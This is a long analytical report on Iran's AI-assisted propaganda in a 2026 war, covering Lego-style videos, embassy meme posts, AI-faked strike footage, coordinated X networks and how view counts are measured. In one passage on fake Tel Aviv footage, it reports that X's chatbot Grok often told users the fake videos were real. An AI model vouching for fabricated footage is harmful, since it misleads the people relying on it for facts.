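The headlines that credited Hemmat with all of Iran's Lego-style videos overstated his role. mako's own article describes him as one of the makers. The confusion may have started with his interview, in which he took responsibility for "the videos". Anyone who had seen only the famous ones could easily assume he meant those.

Details also changed as outlets repeated the story. In mako's version, Hemmat says that the content forces billion-dollar media empires onto the defensive, while in NEWSru.co.il's he says that the United States itself has to spend billions on counter-propaganda. mako's version is probably closer to what he said, because it is printed as a direct quotation.

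Explosive Media has its own presenters and spokesman, so Hemmat can't have made all the videos. He could have contributed to some of the group's work from abroad, but neither outlet reports that he did.

### Who made the Loomer video

Reports from July describe at least three videos that are easy to confuse. Explosive Media published the one in which a medic ticks off Lindsey Graham's name and "Laura" comes next. The Jerusalem Post watched it on the group's Telegram channel, so this attribution is solid.

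Hemmat posted his own video about Graham's death. According to mako, it has more than 100,000 views and its lyrics describe the senator as the first on the list. Both makers used the idea of a list, but they didn't need to coordinate to do so, because mourners had carried a hit list at Khamenei's funeral days before.

The dispute is about a video aimed at Loomer. She said that Explosive Media had followed the Graham video with one called "Bullseye Loomer", and The Jerusalem Post reported this, citing only her. Less than a week later, mako described a recent video on Hemmat's account in which a sniper's crosshairs appear on Loomer's head while a rapper threatens her. NEWSru.co.il also attributes a video about an attempt on Loomer's life to Hemmat.

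The two descriptions, one of a bullseye and the other of crosshairs, seem to refer to the same video. If they do, Hemmat probably made it, since the reports that credit him describe what was on his account. Loomer may have seen a toy version of herself in a gunsight and assumed that it came from Explosive Media, the best-known maker. It is also possible that Explosive Media reposted Hemmat's video, or that each made one. Mourners at the funeral had already held up signs with Loomer's face in crosshairs, so anyone could have copied the image.

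Loomer blamed the Revolutionary Guards for both videos, but if Hemmat made the second, it came from an individual in the United States with no known connection to the Guards. That would not clear Explosive Media of the checklist, which was itself menacing. Loomer told the New York Post that the threats had forced her to increase her security.

### The finding for each maker

The closest tie with good evidence is different for each of the three makers.

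| Maker | Closest tie to the Iranian state with good evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Revayat-e Fath | Ownership, since AFP describes the institute as state-run | Whether its own staff made the Minab film |
| Explosive Media | Commission, by its own admission, along with permission and promotion | Ownership, direction, and whether officials paid for any of the English videos |
| PersiaBoi | None | Any payment, instruction or contact |

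The Wall Street Journal judged that Explosive Media appears to have the rulers' blessing and some financial help from the government. "State-linked" is a fair description, but the evidence does not show that the group is state-run. Calling it "independent" is misleading without mentioning that the government is a customer.

Contracts and invoices would settle most of the remaining questions by showing which body was the customer, what it ordered and whether it paid before or after the first Lego-style video. Messages about scripts would show whether officials asked for changes or approved the videos in advance. The application for "journalist internet" might also help, because somebody in the government must have vouched for the team. The platforms have records of who manages the accounts and where they log in, although a login from Tehran would only confirm what the group already says.

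Outsiders could learn something about the group's funding without any leaks. Many cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so an analyst who had the group's donation addresses could estimate how much supporters have sent. If the total is far too small to support about ten people, even with some income from music, it would be reasonable to ask who pays for the rest. Bank records and messages could reveal whether Hemmat has a sponsor, but nothing reported so far gives much reason to expect one.

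## Iran's wider AI influence effort, from embassies to fake war footage

Iran's embassies are openly part of the Iranian state, and they posted far more than Explosive Media did. Between 28 February and 10 May, 98 embassy and consulate accounts published more than 42,600 posts on X, according to ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026). That is about 590 a day, more than four times their pre-war rate.

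The Lego-style videos were a small part of what Iran and its supporters put online. Iranian diplomats posted jokes mocking Trump, and other accounts passed off old videos and AI-generated scenes as footage of Iranian strikes.

### How the embassies began to post like Trump

Iran's embassy in South Africa had roughly 4,000 followers on X before the war and more than 150,000 fifty days into it. In *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, Sikora and Bodnar (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, attribute such gains largely to a switch to "shitposting". The term is internet slang for posting provocative, low-effort jokes. The war and the new style began together, so comparing the weeks before and after 28 February can't show how much each contributed.

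EBU Spotlight reported that Iran's embassies imitated Trump. On 13 April, the embassy in Thailand wrote, "Open the strait or I will covfefe", repeating his famous 2017 typo, and added his usual sign-off, "Thank you for your attention to this matter."

The embassies also joined in each other's jokes. When Trump swore at Iran in early April and told it to open the Strait of Hormuz, the embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." The embassy in South Africa said the key was under the flowerpot, and the one in Bulgaria added that Epstein's friends needed keys. Trump then set an 8 p.m. deadline for destroying Iranian civilization, and the Zimbabwe account asked whether he could move it to the early afternoon. The account gained more than 71,000 followers in the week after its two jokes, neither of which needed AI.

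Pursuit noted that the AI videos came mostly from embassies in developing countries. The most popular missions were also in such countries. The embassies in South Africa, India and Zimbabwe and the consulate in Hyderabad each received more likes in the first 50 days of the war than all of the roughly 150 accounts ISD monitored had received combined in the 50 days before. But the missions in Japan, Australia and Hungary, all richer countries, are also on ASL19's list of the busiest accounts.

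On 28 April the British government summoned Iran's ambassador over a post on the London embassy's Telegram channel, saying the post could encourage violence. Iran's other embassies could perhaps be ruder with less risk, since a host government on better terms with Tehran might have ignored such a post.

Most of the intended readers were outside the missions' host countries. ASL19, which helps Iranians get around internet censorship, found that 55.6% of the posts were in English. Spanish was next at 9.9%, then Arabic at 7.4%. Some missions did write for local readers. Those in southern Africa referred to regional politics and popular culture, according to the Mail & Guardian.

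It is unclear who directs the accounts, or whether local media teams help run them. Reposts made up 44% of their output, and the accounts they reposted most included those of the foreign minister and state media, which suggests some central guidance. A group chat would have been enough to coordinate the jokes about the keys, though.

### The Jesus video from Tajikistan

The embassies' biggest success was a ten-second video reply that remixed Trump's picture of himself as a Christ-like healer. bne IntelliNews' *Jesus punches Trump in face in AI video posted by Iran's embassy* (2026) reports that the embassy in Tajikistan posted it on Tuesday 14 April, two days after the original picture. Pursuit gives the date as 15 April.

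The clip begins with Trump's own picture. A voice says, "Your reckoning has come," and Jesus flies down and punches him in the face. Trump falls, bleeding, into a pit of fire.

Pursuit reported that the post had more than 17 million views within 24 hours. EBU Spotlight counted 23.4 million after just over two days, and ISD recorded 24.1 million, the most for any embassy post in its 50-day study. So about 70% of the views came on the first day, while people were still arguing about the original. Trump had already deleted his picture, but the embassy could assume nearly everyone had seen it.

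The embassy may not have made the clip. Torre News' *Jesus slaps Trump in AI clip shared by Iran* reported that it was already circulating online. That is a thin source, but the embassies often shared videos they found online. On the same Tuesday, the Tajikistan account shared another AI video, in which Epstein's head hovers over Trump's shoulder and Epstein then takes over his body. It carried the logo of TheForbiddenClothes, a meme account that sells merchandise and has posted that the moon landing was "faked". If the embassy also found the Jesus clip online, its speed is much less impressive, because it only had to choose a video and post it.

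### What the embassies wanted people to hear

EBU Spotlight found that the posts followed existing quarrels in the West. Epstein was the most persistent subject. When Trump attacked Pope Leo, the embassy in Belarus shared a headline praising the pope for standing up to him. After Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, also fell out with Trump over the pope, the embassy in Thailand soon said it loved Italian food, football and about a dozen places from Rome to Sicily.

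The Thai account also posted an image styled like a "Trump 2028" campaign logo that read "Trump $20.28 per gallon". Americans had been sharing the same image since March. The post didn't mention that Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz.

Mahsa Aminolahi, an Iranian journalist who contributes to EBU Spotlight, agrees with Kantz Feder that the message is old. She believes it found a larger audience because anti-imperialist feeling had grown in the West since Israel's campaign in Gaza.

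ASL19 also found serious posts from the missions, including threats that "no one is safe", praise for Iran's missiles and many posts about the children killed in Minab. Some posts compared toxic rain in Tehran with the black rain that fell after the bombing of Hiroshima. ADL's list of antisemitic posts by the embassies includes a 45-second AI video from Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe, in which the man running an American command centre is revealed to be Netanyahu in a Trump mask.

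The mockery continued after the heavy fighting ended. By 4 November, just after the US midterm elections, Iran's embassy in India had posted an AI video of men throwing Trump into a dumpster labelled "Hazardous Waste", according to Israel National News' *Iran mocks Trump for midterm losses* (2026).

At least one embassy also posted a fake that could easily pass for a photograph. Iran's embassy in Austria shared a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack and linked it to the Minab strike. Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the picture was AI-generated.

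### Old footage and invented attacks

The easiest way to fake a strike is to put a new caption on an old video. Early in the war, Maram Susli, a commentator based in Australia, posted a clip of a burning building on X and called it "Footage of CIA headquarters in Dubai". Summers identified it in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) as a fire in a residential block in the neighbouring city of Sharjah that several news organisations had covered in October 2015.

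Susli also posted a picture of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower, apparently on fire. Summers used TinEye to search for earlier copies of the image and found a 2015 newspaper article explaining that the tower was standing in fog.

Fact-checkers can expose recycled footage by finding an earlier copy. AI-generated footage is harder to expose because there may be no original event to find, although a fact-checker can sometimes find the maker. On 3 March an X user posted a video that appeared to show Tel Aviv under attack, with an Arabic caption that began "Israel is burning now." Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, ran it through four detection tools, which put the likelihood that it was AI-generated at between 79% and just over 98%. She also noticed that smoke drifted off in odd clumps and that parked cars were crumpled although nothing seemed to have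 hit them.

Her best evidence was a Facebook page and a linked Instagram account that had published the clip a day earlier. Their captions read like instructions to a video generator and ended with a note that the video was made with AI "for entertainment purposes only". SEE Check's *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War* names the Facebook page as Vids Booster. Other people posted the video without the caption, so the AI label was lost. Much the same happened with the kneeling soldiers that Trump shared in November.

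The false claim was believable because Iranian missiles did hit central Israel that day. Several other fakes of Tel Aviv were circulating. BBC Verify found one of them in more than 300 posts, and X's chatbot, Grok, often replied that it was real when users asked, according to the report republished by MyJoyOnline. Another was shared with the claim that it had been "verified as genuine", but AAP's *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* pointed out that the Israeli flag in it was misshapen.

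The best-documented fake of an American base came from the Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language newspaper. It posted two satellite pictures on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) matched the first picture to a Google Earth image of the US naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025.

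The second picture was an AI-altered copy of the first. BBC Verify spotted three vehicles parked in exactly the same places in both, although the pictures were supposedly taken a year apart. Google's detection tool, SynthID, also found the hidden watermark that the company's AI tools add to images. The post had drawn more than 950,000 views by late March.

Iran had in fact hit that base, and real satellite pictures show damage there, including to the white dome that appears in the fake. Al Jazeera reported that two missiles had also struck the Al Udeid base in Qatar. The newspaper had a real strike to report at either base, but it illustrated its story with a fake picture of the wrong one. Real satellite pictures were scarce, and few readers know what bomb damage looks like from orbit.

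Fakes were still appearing on 9 August, when an X account called "Iran Mil Updates" posted a video that it said showed Iran bombing Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) found that the clip was old and AI-generated.

AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) reported within days of the first strikes that supporters of both sides were spreading falsehoods. Factnameh's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* also found that AI content served more than one side. Some of it showed Iran's rulers as weak and humiliated.

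### State media, sympathisers and people after money

Fake footage that flatters Iran can come from outside Iran. The Tehran Times is state-linked, and accounts associated with the Iranian government shared an AI-generated video of a burning high-rise in Bahrain, according to FOX 21's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation*, an Associated Press report. In the video, a man's elbow passed through a backpack.

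Other accounts hide their connection to the state. Researchers at Clemson University linked about 60 of them to the Revolutionary Guards. The people running them posed, for example, as Latina women in Texas and California or as residents of the British Isles, and built followings by posting about immigration or Scottish independence. After 28 February they switched to defending Iran.

Sympathisers are harder to classify. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told Tuquero that accounts that use AI to repeat the government's narratives could belong to real supporters or to contractors. The two groups overlap inside Iran because internet access there would go to "those who can carry our voice further", according to a government spokesperson on 10 March.

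Many of the people who post fakes do it for money. X shares revenue with users whose posts attract a lot of attention. Timothy Graham, a digital media expert at the Queensland University of Technology, called viral AI content "basically a money printer". He told BBC Verify that X paid about $8 to $12 per million views by verified users, and that an account needed five million views in three months to qualify.

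By his figures, though, a fake with 30 million qualifying views would earn only $240 to $360. That is little money for an American, but the video costs almost nothing to make, and one person can run many accounts. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had traced 31 hacked accounts posting AI war videos to one man in Pakistan. Max Lesser, an analyst who tracks Iranian propaganda, has also seen accounts in India and Pakistan that appeared to spread false claims for profit.

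Bier said that 99% of the accounts spreading such videos did so for the payments. This is hard to check because X doesn't publish the data. Users seeking money are also a less embarrassing problem for a platform than foreign governments. The Associated Press gave state actors much of the blame. Both could be right, since a few official accounts can reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones.

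Melanie Smith of ISD told the Associated Press that state actors' videos were better targeted and usually supported a specific claim about the war. These traits may help sort hundreds of posts, but they won't show who made a particular video. Official accounts also share other people's work. CSIS's *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days* describes Iranian embassies and state media figures boosting posts from coordinated pro-Iran networks. ISD found two such networks on X, with only about 20 accounts each.

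### Max Lesser's account of the whole effort

Lesser works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. At *AI on the Front Line* (2026), an FDD panel on 6 May, his colleagues called for tougher sanctions and grouped Iran with Russia, China and North Korea in an "Axis of Aggressors". Siskind and Chernin (2026), also of FDD, want the US government to rebuild its offices for countering foreign propaganda. These positions give FDD a reason to make Iran's propaganda look formidable.

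Lesser described each group's role in RFE/RL's *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes*, an interview published a week later. The Basij, a volunteer paramilitary force, has propaganda units that mostly target Iranians at home and abroad. FDD has documented hundreds of their accounts and suspects there are thousands. Units of the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry combine propaganda with hacking. The state broadcaster, IRIB, puts out claims at home that later spread abroad. Civilians also contribute, some more independently than others.

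He placed Explosive Media in this last group and said it was unclear whether its members took orders. His list leaves out the foreign ministry, which runs the embassies.

Lesser's most concrete evidence shows volunteers being taught to use AI. During the June 2025 war, FDD found a network of people posing as Israelis and posting demoralising messages such as "I'm losing all hope." Their organisers posted videos on a public Telegram channel teaching recruits to translate from Persian into English with ChatGPT. Lesser thought the carelessness of doing this in public pointed to someone outside the government. FDD also found a YouTube channel associated with the Basij that taught people to make content with AI.

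Lesser doesn't credit AI alone for Iran's success in 2026. Before the 2024 US election, Iranian operators used AI to write articles for fake American news sites, including one called Savannah Times, and sometimes left their chatbot prompts in the text. None of the sites went viral. Lesser thinks the models have since improved and that Iran has begun to trust young people who know how people talk online. He considers a good story more powerful than a deepfake because fact-checkers can disprove a false claim more easily than they can counter a narrative.

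The popularity of "We've lost the keys" supports his point. Sikora and Bodnar also emphasise humour and familiarity with internet culture, and note that researchers used to regard Iran's messaging as unsophisticated. A 2021 study co-written by Alimardani examined 9.3 million tweets from earlier Iranian operations and found that more than 86% of the Arabic ones had received no interactions.

Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* gives AI more credit. The security intelligence company judged in July that AI had "almost certainly" sped up Iran's propaganda and widened its reach. The gain in speed is obvious from the Lego-style videos, but the wider reach is harder to attribute to AI because some plain text also did well.

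Lesser's picture of many separate actors also has support from *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a study of the June 2025 war by the social network analysis company Graphika. It distinguished between state media, fake accounts and pro-Iran hackers, although together they "clouded the information space".

In March, Meta said it had removed an Iran-linked operation with 294 Instagram accounts, whose invented characters included an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist. But it said it had not yet seen new campaigns tied to the war, and that such operations usually take time to set up.

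Lesser told RFE/RL that he had seen no concrete evidence that Iran, Russia and China were coordinating their propaganda behind the scenes. He thinks they copy one another's tactics and reuse one another's content. He is most convincing here because his findings don't support the warnings of an axis made by his employer, FDD.

### Open mockery and disguised fakery

The embassy in Tajikistan didn't mind if people could see that its Jesus was AI-generated, but the Tehran Times needed readers not to notice its use of AI. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction, based on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. It sorts AI depictions by whether the AI is obvious or hidden and whether they promote or attack their subject. The categories were mainly meant for depictions of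 election candidates, but Iran's wartime material includes all four combinations.

| | Attacks an opponent | Promotes Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious AI | Jesus punching Trump | Iranian leaders bathed in heavenly light |
| Hidden AI | The bloodstained backpack | The destroyed "radar in Qatar" |

Indian creators told the researchers that they often made the AI obvious, for instance with a label or a cartoonish look, to reduce legal and reputational risks. Iranian diplomats have little to fear from American courts, but getting caught with a fake can still hurt them. Children did die in Minab, but once fact-checkers had exposed the backpack picture, people who denied the bombing could use it as evidence, an irony that Alimardani called "devastating". The Jesus clip avoids this risk because it is obviously AI-generated.

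Jokes are meant to influence how people feel about Trump or Iran. Sikora and Bodnar worry that the embassies' wit has helped people forget Iran's human rights abuses, though they measured engagement, not opinions. Fake footage of a strike works only if people believe the strike happened, and it can do harm before anyone checks it. While Iranian drones and missiles were threatening Dubai, an AI video of the Burj Khalifa in flames drew tens of millions of views. Seeing many fakes also makes people doubt real footage.

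Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, argues in *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back* that these problems need different remedies. She would use labels, watermarks and detection against deceptive images, and sanctions, exposure and cyber operations against covert networks. None of these does much about an embassy that posts jokes under its own name, because "you can't fact-check a joke". To counter such posts, she would publicise Iran's repression and rebuild America's public broadcasters overseas.

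Her line about jokes is slightly too strong. Fact-checkers did correct the Lego-style video in which Iran captures an American airman. But a correction doesn't make the toy Trump less funny, and people who shared the video as a joke have little reason to take it down.

Labels on images would also miss some hidden uses of AI. Daepp and colleagues think the main danger is efficiency, because AI lets the same number of people write in more languages and vary their wording to avoid detection. The volunteers who posed as despairing Israelis used ChatGPT in much this way. Their posts contained no visual errors such as crumpled cars or misshapen flags, and nobody could fact-check a statement like "I'm losing all hope". The volunteers were lying about who they were, and FDD could see how they worked because the organisers had left their Telegram channel public.

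## How the videos spread and what the view counts measure

Most people who saw Explosive Media's videos probably saw them on somebody else's account. State outlets, influencers and ordinary users copied the clips from one platform to another, and reported views soon reached tens of millions. Some published totals are far higher, but they mostly count other pro-Iran material, such as fake war footage.

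### One clip's route out of Telegram

In an early clip, a toy Trump wakes in a cold sweat while Iran attacks American warships. Forbes reported on 28 March that Graphika had traced the clip to Explosive Media's Telegram channel. The Guards-affiliated agency Tasnim and the Russian state outlet RT both reposted it within an hour. RT's post on X drew 850,000 views.

The reposts mattered because a Telegram channel's posts go mainly to its followers, and this channel had built its following with clips in Farsi. RT has a large foreign audience, and X also recommends posts to people who don't follow the account. Tasnim's repost was less useful for reaching Americans, but it probably reassured other pro-government accounts that the clip was safe to share.

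Still, 850,000 views is small compared with the views that came later. Accounts located in Iran or Russia drew only about 4 million of the 83 million views that RRM Canada counted in March. Its breakdown by platform lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, so the count appears to leave out X, where RT posted. State media may have drawn more views than were counted, but it would take dozens of posts as popular as RT's to raise that share substantially.

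Videos by other makers spread differently. Graphika's *Iran War* (2026), a running log of online activity, tracks the spread of one by Mahdi Hemmat, the PersiaBoi creator in Wisconsin. On 5 May Trump suspended Project Freedom, an American operation to escort ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Within hours Hemmat posted a Lego-style video mocking the reversal on X, and it later spread to Facebook and Instagram. Some of the Facebook accounts that posted this kind of mockery had varied interests and no obvious shared politics.

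### The group's own posts and other people's

By late March, Explosive Media's most popular Instagram post, which featured toy versions of Trump and Netanyahu, had just over 260,000 views. A Brazilian user with nearly 400,000 followers had drawn 2.5 million by reposting a video on X. That is more than six views per follower, so X must have shown the post to many people who don't follow the user.

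The well-known video "One Vengeance for All" had around 150,000 views on X, according to Azernews. That is a respectable number for a small studio, but not enough to make the group famous.

RRM Canada's figures also suggest that the audience came mostly from reposts. Explosive Media says it uploads its videos from inside Iran. If the recorded locations are right, views of the group's own posts are included in those 4 million, and posts from accounts in other countries drew about 95% of the total. The group may well use a VPN, software that hides a user's location, in which case some of its views are counted under other countries.

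News organisations also helped spread the videos, since showing a clip brings it more viewers even when the journalist is criticising it. RRM Canada thinks that coverage by the BBC, CNN and the New York Times added to the videos' popularity. The British channel GB News posted one on its own TikTok account.

The comparison between the Instagram post and the Brazilian repost is rough. It sets the group's best result on one platform against an unusually successful repost on another, and the two posts may not have shown the same video. The group may also have drawn many more views on TikTok, where the Lego-style videos got more views than on any other platform RRM Canada examined. The platforms also count views slightly differently.

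### What each platform counts

On X, anyone who is logged in and sees a post counts as a viewer, including its author, according to X's *About view counts*. The video doesn't have to play. Each appearance of the post on a screen adds a view, according to X's documentation for developers, so someone who scrolls past the same post twice adds two views.

X also keeps a separate count for each video, which combines the plays from every post that contains it. A researcher who added up that count across three reposts of the same video would count each play three times.

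Instagram's rule is similar. Tubefilter (2024) reported that Instagram would record a view whenever content starts to play or appears on a user's screen. Meta also offers a combined count of plays on Instagram and Facebook for videos shared on both, according to its *Instagram Platform*. TikTok is generally understood to count a view as soon as a video starts.

For most of the war, YouTube was stricter, counting a view of an ordinary video only if the viewer clicked on it or kept watching past the first few seconds. Since 24 August, YouTube (2026) has counted a view from the first frame, even if the video starts playing only because someone's cursor is resting on it. It now calls the older measure an "engaged view". YouTube totals from April and October are therefore not directly comparable.

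X and Instagram have similar enough rules for counting views that the rules probably don't explain a tenfold gap. But neither count measures how many people watched to the end or had the sound on. This matters a great deal for the Lego-style videos because much of their message is in the rap lyrics, and a person who sees half a second of one on mute gets almost none of the argument.

X records how far into a video its users get. That would be a much better measure than the view count, but none of the main studies of pro-Iran content reports it.

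### The totals and what they include

Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells services for detecting disinformation, reported totals of 145 million views in *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) and 40 million in *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content* (2026). ISD published the largest total, more than a billion. Of the four totals below, only RRM Canada's is a count of Lego-style videos.

| Views | Counted by | Period in 2026 | Platforms | Content |
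|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 million | Cyabra | 28 February to 7 March | TikTok, Facebook, X, Instagram | Pro-Iran posts, mostly fake war footage |
| 40 million | Cyabra | Up to 23 March | TikTok, Facebook | Fake American funerals, suffering soldiers and grieving children |
| Over 1 billion | ISD | 28 February to 27 March | X | Pro-Iran posts of all kinds from two networks |
| 83 million | RRM Canada | March | TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube | Explosive Media's Lego-style videos |

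Cyabra's figure of 145 million is the total number of views on about 37,000 posts, and 105 million of those views were on TikTok. Many of the posts showed invented Iranian strikes on Israel, Dubai or American aircraft carriers. Others showed imaginary weapons, including an Iranian stealth bomber that looked like the American B-2, or claimed that the US had wasted its bombs on aircraft painted on a runway.

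The report doesn't mention Lego-style videos and could hardly have included many, because Explosive Media released its first on 7 March, the last day Cyabra covered. Some later accounts still credit all 145 million views to the Lego-style videos. J-Wire's *Iran War and AI fuel fake images* (2026) also departs from the report, attributing the figure to TikTok accounts alone and to the first two weeks of the war.

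Cyabra found tens of thousands of fake accounts, 19% of the accounts it examined. Even 20,000 fake accounts would mean it examined about 105,000 in total, far more than the number of posts, so most of the accounts must have been sharing or commenting.

Cyabra estimated that content from fake accounts had 18 million "potential views", or about an eighth of the total. The fraction is approximate because potential views are not the same as recorded views. Still, most of the views probably came from accounts that Cyabra had not identified as fake, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the campaign "did not spread organically".

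Some of the posting was certainly coordinated. Many accounts posted the same videos with nearly the same captions. Cyabra counted 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC on 5 March, compared with an average of about 190 an hour over the whole period. But war news could have caused some of that burst, and people who copy videos for money would also produce identical posts.

The evidence that Iran ran the campaign is weaker. Cyabra relies largely on themes and a hashtag, #israelterroriststate, that also appeared in an operation it had linked to Iran in 2024, but ordinary opponents of Israel can use the same hashtag. Cyabra also has a commercial reason to find large, coordinated campaigns, because it sells services to counter them. Its numbers may still be right, but they need confirmation from a source without that interest.

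The 40 million views went to videos from 47 accounts that Cyabra judged to be fake. The videos showed coffins draped in American flags, soldiers in distress, and children mourning their parents or begging them not to leave. Cyabra thinks that hundreds of them came from only two or three prompts. One account, which had built a following with harmless videos of children before turning to the war, drew 17 million of the 40 million views, according to Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*. Another posted seven videos within a minute.

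### Two networks on X

ISD's analysts started with accounts that X recommended to them in its "For You" feed. They recorded each account's name changes, location and paid status by hand, then used software to see which accounts reposted one another. They found two groups, which they named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. The first had 23 accounts and 772 million views, and the second had 18 accounts and 370 million.

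The evidence of coordination is strong. In BRICS4CLICKS, 82% of reposts were of other accounts in the network, and in Verified4War, 91% were. Most of the accounts posed as news outlets or as commentary accounts about public figures and armies. One, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times since 2021 and supplied about 40% of Verified4War's views.

But ISD found no firm evidence that a government ran either network, and it couldn't tell whether the people behind them wanted money or influence. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat did share some BRICS4CLICKS posts.

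The Lego-style videos were a minor part of this activity. ISD mentions them once, among the viral clips that Verified4War shared after Iranian state media had already posted them. The most popular BRICS4CLICKS post named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and Verified4War's most successful post was a false rumour that Netanyahu had died. RRM Canada later cited the billion views as an estimate for Iran's "broader AI-driven operations", although many of the posts had nothing to do with AI and the networks may not have been Iran's.

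### Repeat views and fake viewers

A billion views can come from a much smaller audience. BRICS4CLICKS published around 900 posts a day, and Verified4War about 70. If ten million people had each seen four of these posts a day, the two networks would have reached their combined total of 1.14 billion views in four weeks. The real audience could have been several times larger or smaller.

The same problem affects the 83 million views of Lego-style videos. RRM Canada sometimes describes the number as views and sometimes as "users". It almost certainly counts views rather than people, since the chart behind it shows total views, and fans of the series presumably watched more than one video. RRM Canada also estimates that 200 million users probably saw at least one video in March. It points out that its count missed some views because platforms often removed the videos, but it doesn't show how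 it arrived at the higher figure. The 83 million is the better number to quote, as a minimum count of views.

Automated accounts can also inflate view totals. They can view posts themselves, but about 40 accounts viewing one another's posts would add almost nothing to a billion views. They probably add more views by making a post look popular, so that the platform recommends it to real people. Cyabra saw fake accounts flood some of the videos with comments, apparently for this purpose.

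Real people with large audiences similarly boosted the X networks. Accounts with more than 500,000 followers reposted, quoted or replied to the networks' posts about 130 times. ISD accepts that fake activity probably inflated the networks' popularity, but no one has established by how much. Separating real viewers from fake ones would require the platforms' own records.

### How many of the viewers were American

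None of these studies gives the American share of the audience. RRM Canada divides its view counts by the location of the accounts that posted the videos (Iran, Russia or everywhere else), not the location of the viewers. The videos are in English and full of American politics, but the Brazilian repost shows that they also appealed to people elsewhere.

The closest thing to an estimate concerns a different kind of content on a much smaller platform. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* examined about 9,000 posts from the feeds of 19 Bluesky accounts, chosen because they behaved like known Iranian operations. CSIS doesn't claim that Iran ran them. Posts that played on divisions over the war reached an estimated 293,666 users. About half of Bluesky's web traffic came from the United States in 2025, so perhaps 150,000 of those users were American.

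One can only guess how many Americans saw the Lego-style videos. If a quarter of the 83 million views were American and each viewer accounted for five of them, about four million Americans, a little over 1% of the population, would have seen at least one video in March. With half the views and two per viewer, the figure would be about 21 million. The published totals are consistent with either a small online crowd or a sizeable minority of the country.

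### Americans who passed them on

Many Americans shared the videos because they liked them. RTÉ News reported that the war's unpopularity helped the clips spread without much organised promotion, and quoted a TikTok user who hadn't expected to be "getting my news from Lego videos" this year. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told France 24 that the material was circulating in communities "critical of the war and hungry for this messaging", according to Blavity.

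Blavity's own example is a TikTok post by an account called RogueDNC, apparently named after the Democratic National Committee. The caption says the video is a new one from the "Explosive News Team in Iran", so people who shared the post could have seen where the video came from.

A few of these accounts may have belonged to Iranian operators posing as Americans, like the ones Tuquero described. But the known network was small, and laughing at a video of a toy Trump is little reason to suspect someone of working for the Revolutionary Guards.

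The New Yorker reported at the start of April that No Kings protesters had used the videos' images of Trump in their demonstrations. Michigan Public's *At 'No Kings' rallies, anti-Trump protesters speak out against ICE 'cruelty'* (2026) reported that the movement held nationwide rallies on 28 March, with the war among the main grievances, and that the organisers expected their biggest turnout yet. There is no count of how many protesters used the images, and it may have been a small fraction.

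The pictures had an obvious appeal for No Kings protesters. In the "L.O.S.E.R." video, Trump wears a king's crown and stands on a chessboard surrounded by soldiers, an image that would suit a No Kings placard almost unchanged. The movement had been marching against him since well before the war, so its members already had their own reasons to use it. Someone carrying the image may not have known about Explosive Media, or may not have cared. Platform view counts don't include people who see the image on a placard, even if there are thousands of them.

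## What the platforms and the US government did about the videos

YouTube banned Explosive Media in the spring, and X took down one of the group's most menacing videos in July. Instagram blocked the group for only a few hours, and TikTok and Telegram apparently took no action against its main accounts. The US government said almost nothing in public about the Lego-style videos.

### When YouTube removed the channel

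Published dates for the ban range from 27 March to 12 April, most likely because YouTube removed the group twice.

According to The Star's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026), a YouTube spokesman told AFP on 15 April that the company had suspended the channel on 27 March. This is the earliest date given, and it is consistent with a Politico newsletter of 7 April that mentioned the removal of the group's original channel. By 10 April, the group was complaining on X that YouTube had taken its channel down "again", as Combs reported. *Legos at War* gives the date as 12 April, two days after that complaint.

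The group may have opened a second channel after losing the first. Or YouTube may have restored the first one for a while, since The Jerusalem Post reported that the March suspension came before the final removal. Either way, the group probably still had a channel at the end of March. Middle East Eye's *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos* describes two videos from before the ban. One of them, about victims of American violence from Native Americans to the children of Gaza, seems to be "One Vengeance for All", which came out on 29 March.

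### YouTube's reason and the group's

YouTube said it had terminated the channel for breaking its rules on "spam, deceptive practices and scams", but didn't say what the group had done. The National (2026) found in the company's policy guide that these rules cover misleading thumbnails, spam in comments, financial scams, the unauthorised use of other people's content and links that lead viewers to other sites.

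The group, however, said YouTube had removed the channel for "violent content", and asked, "Seriously! Are our LEGO-style animations actually violent?" Both accounts could be true if YouTube gave different reasons for the first and second removals, or if an automated notice about one video mentioned violence before a reviewer looked at the whole channel.

None of the examples in the policy guide obviously fits. The videos were plainly cartoons, and the pro-Iran group that made them put its logo on them. The group's appeal for donations in Bitcoin and Solana might look like a scam, but it appeared on Telegram, and The National dates it to 15 April, after the ban.

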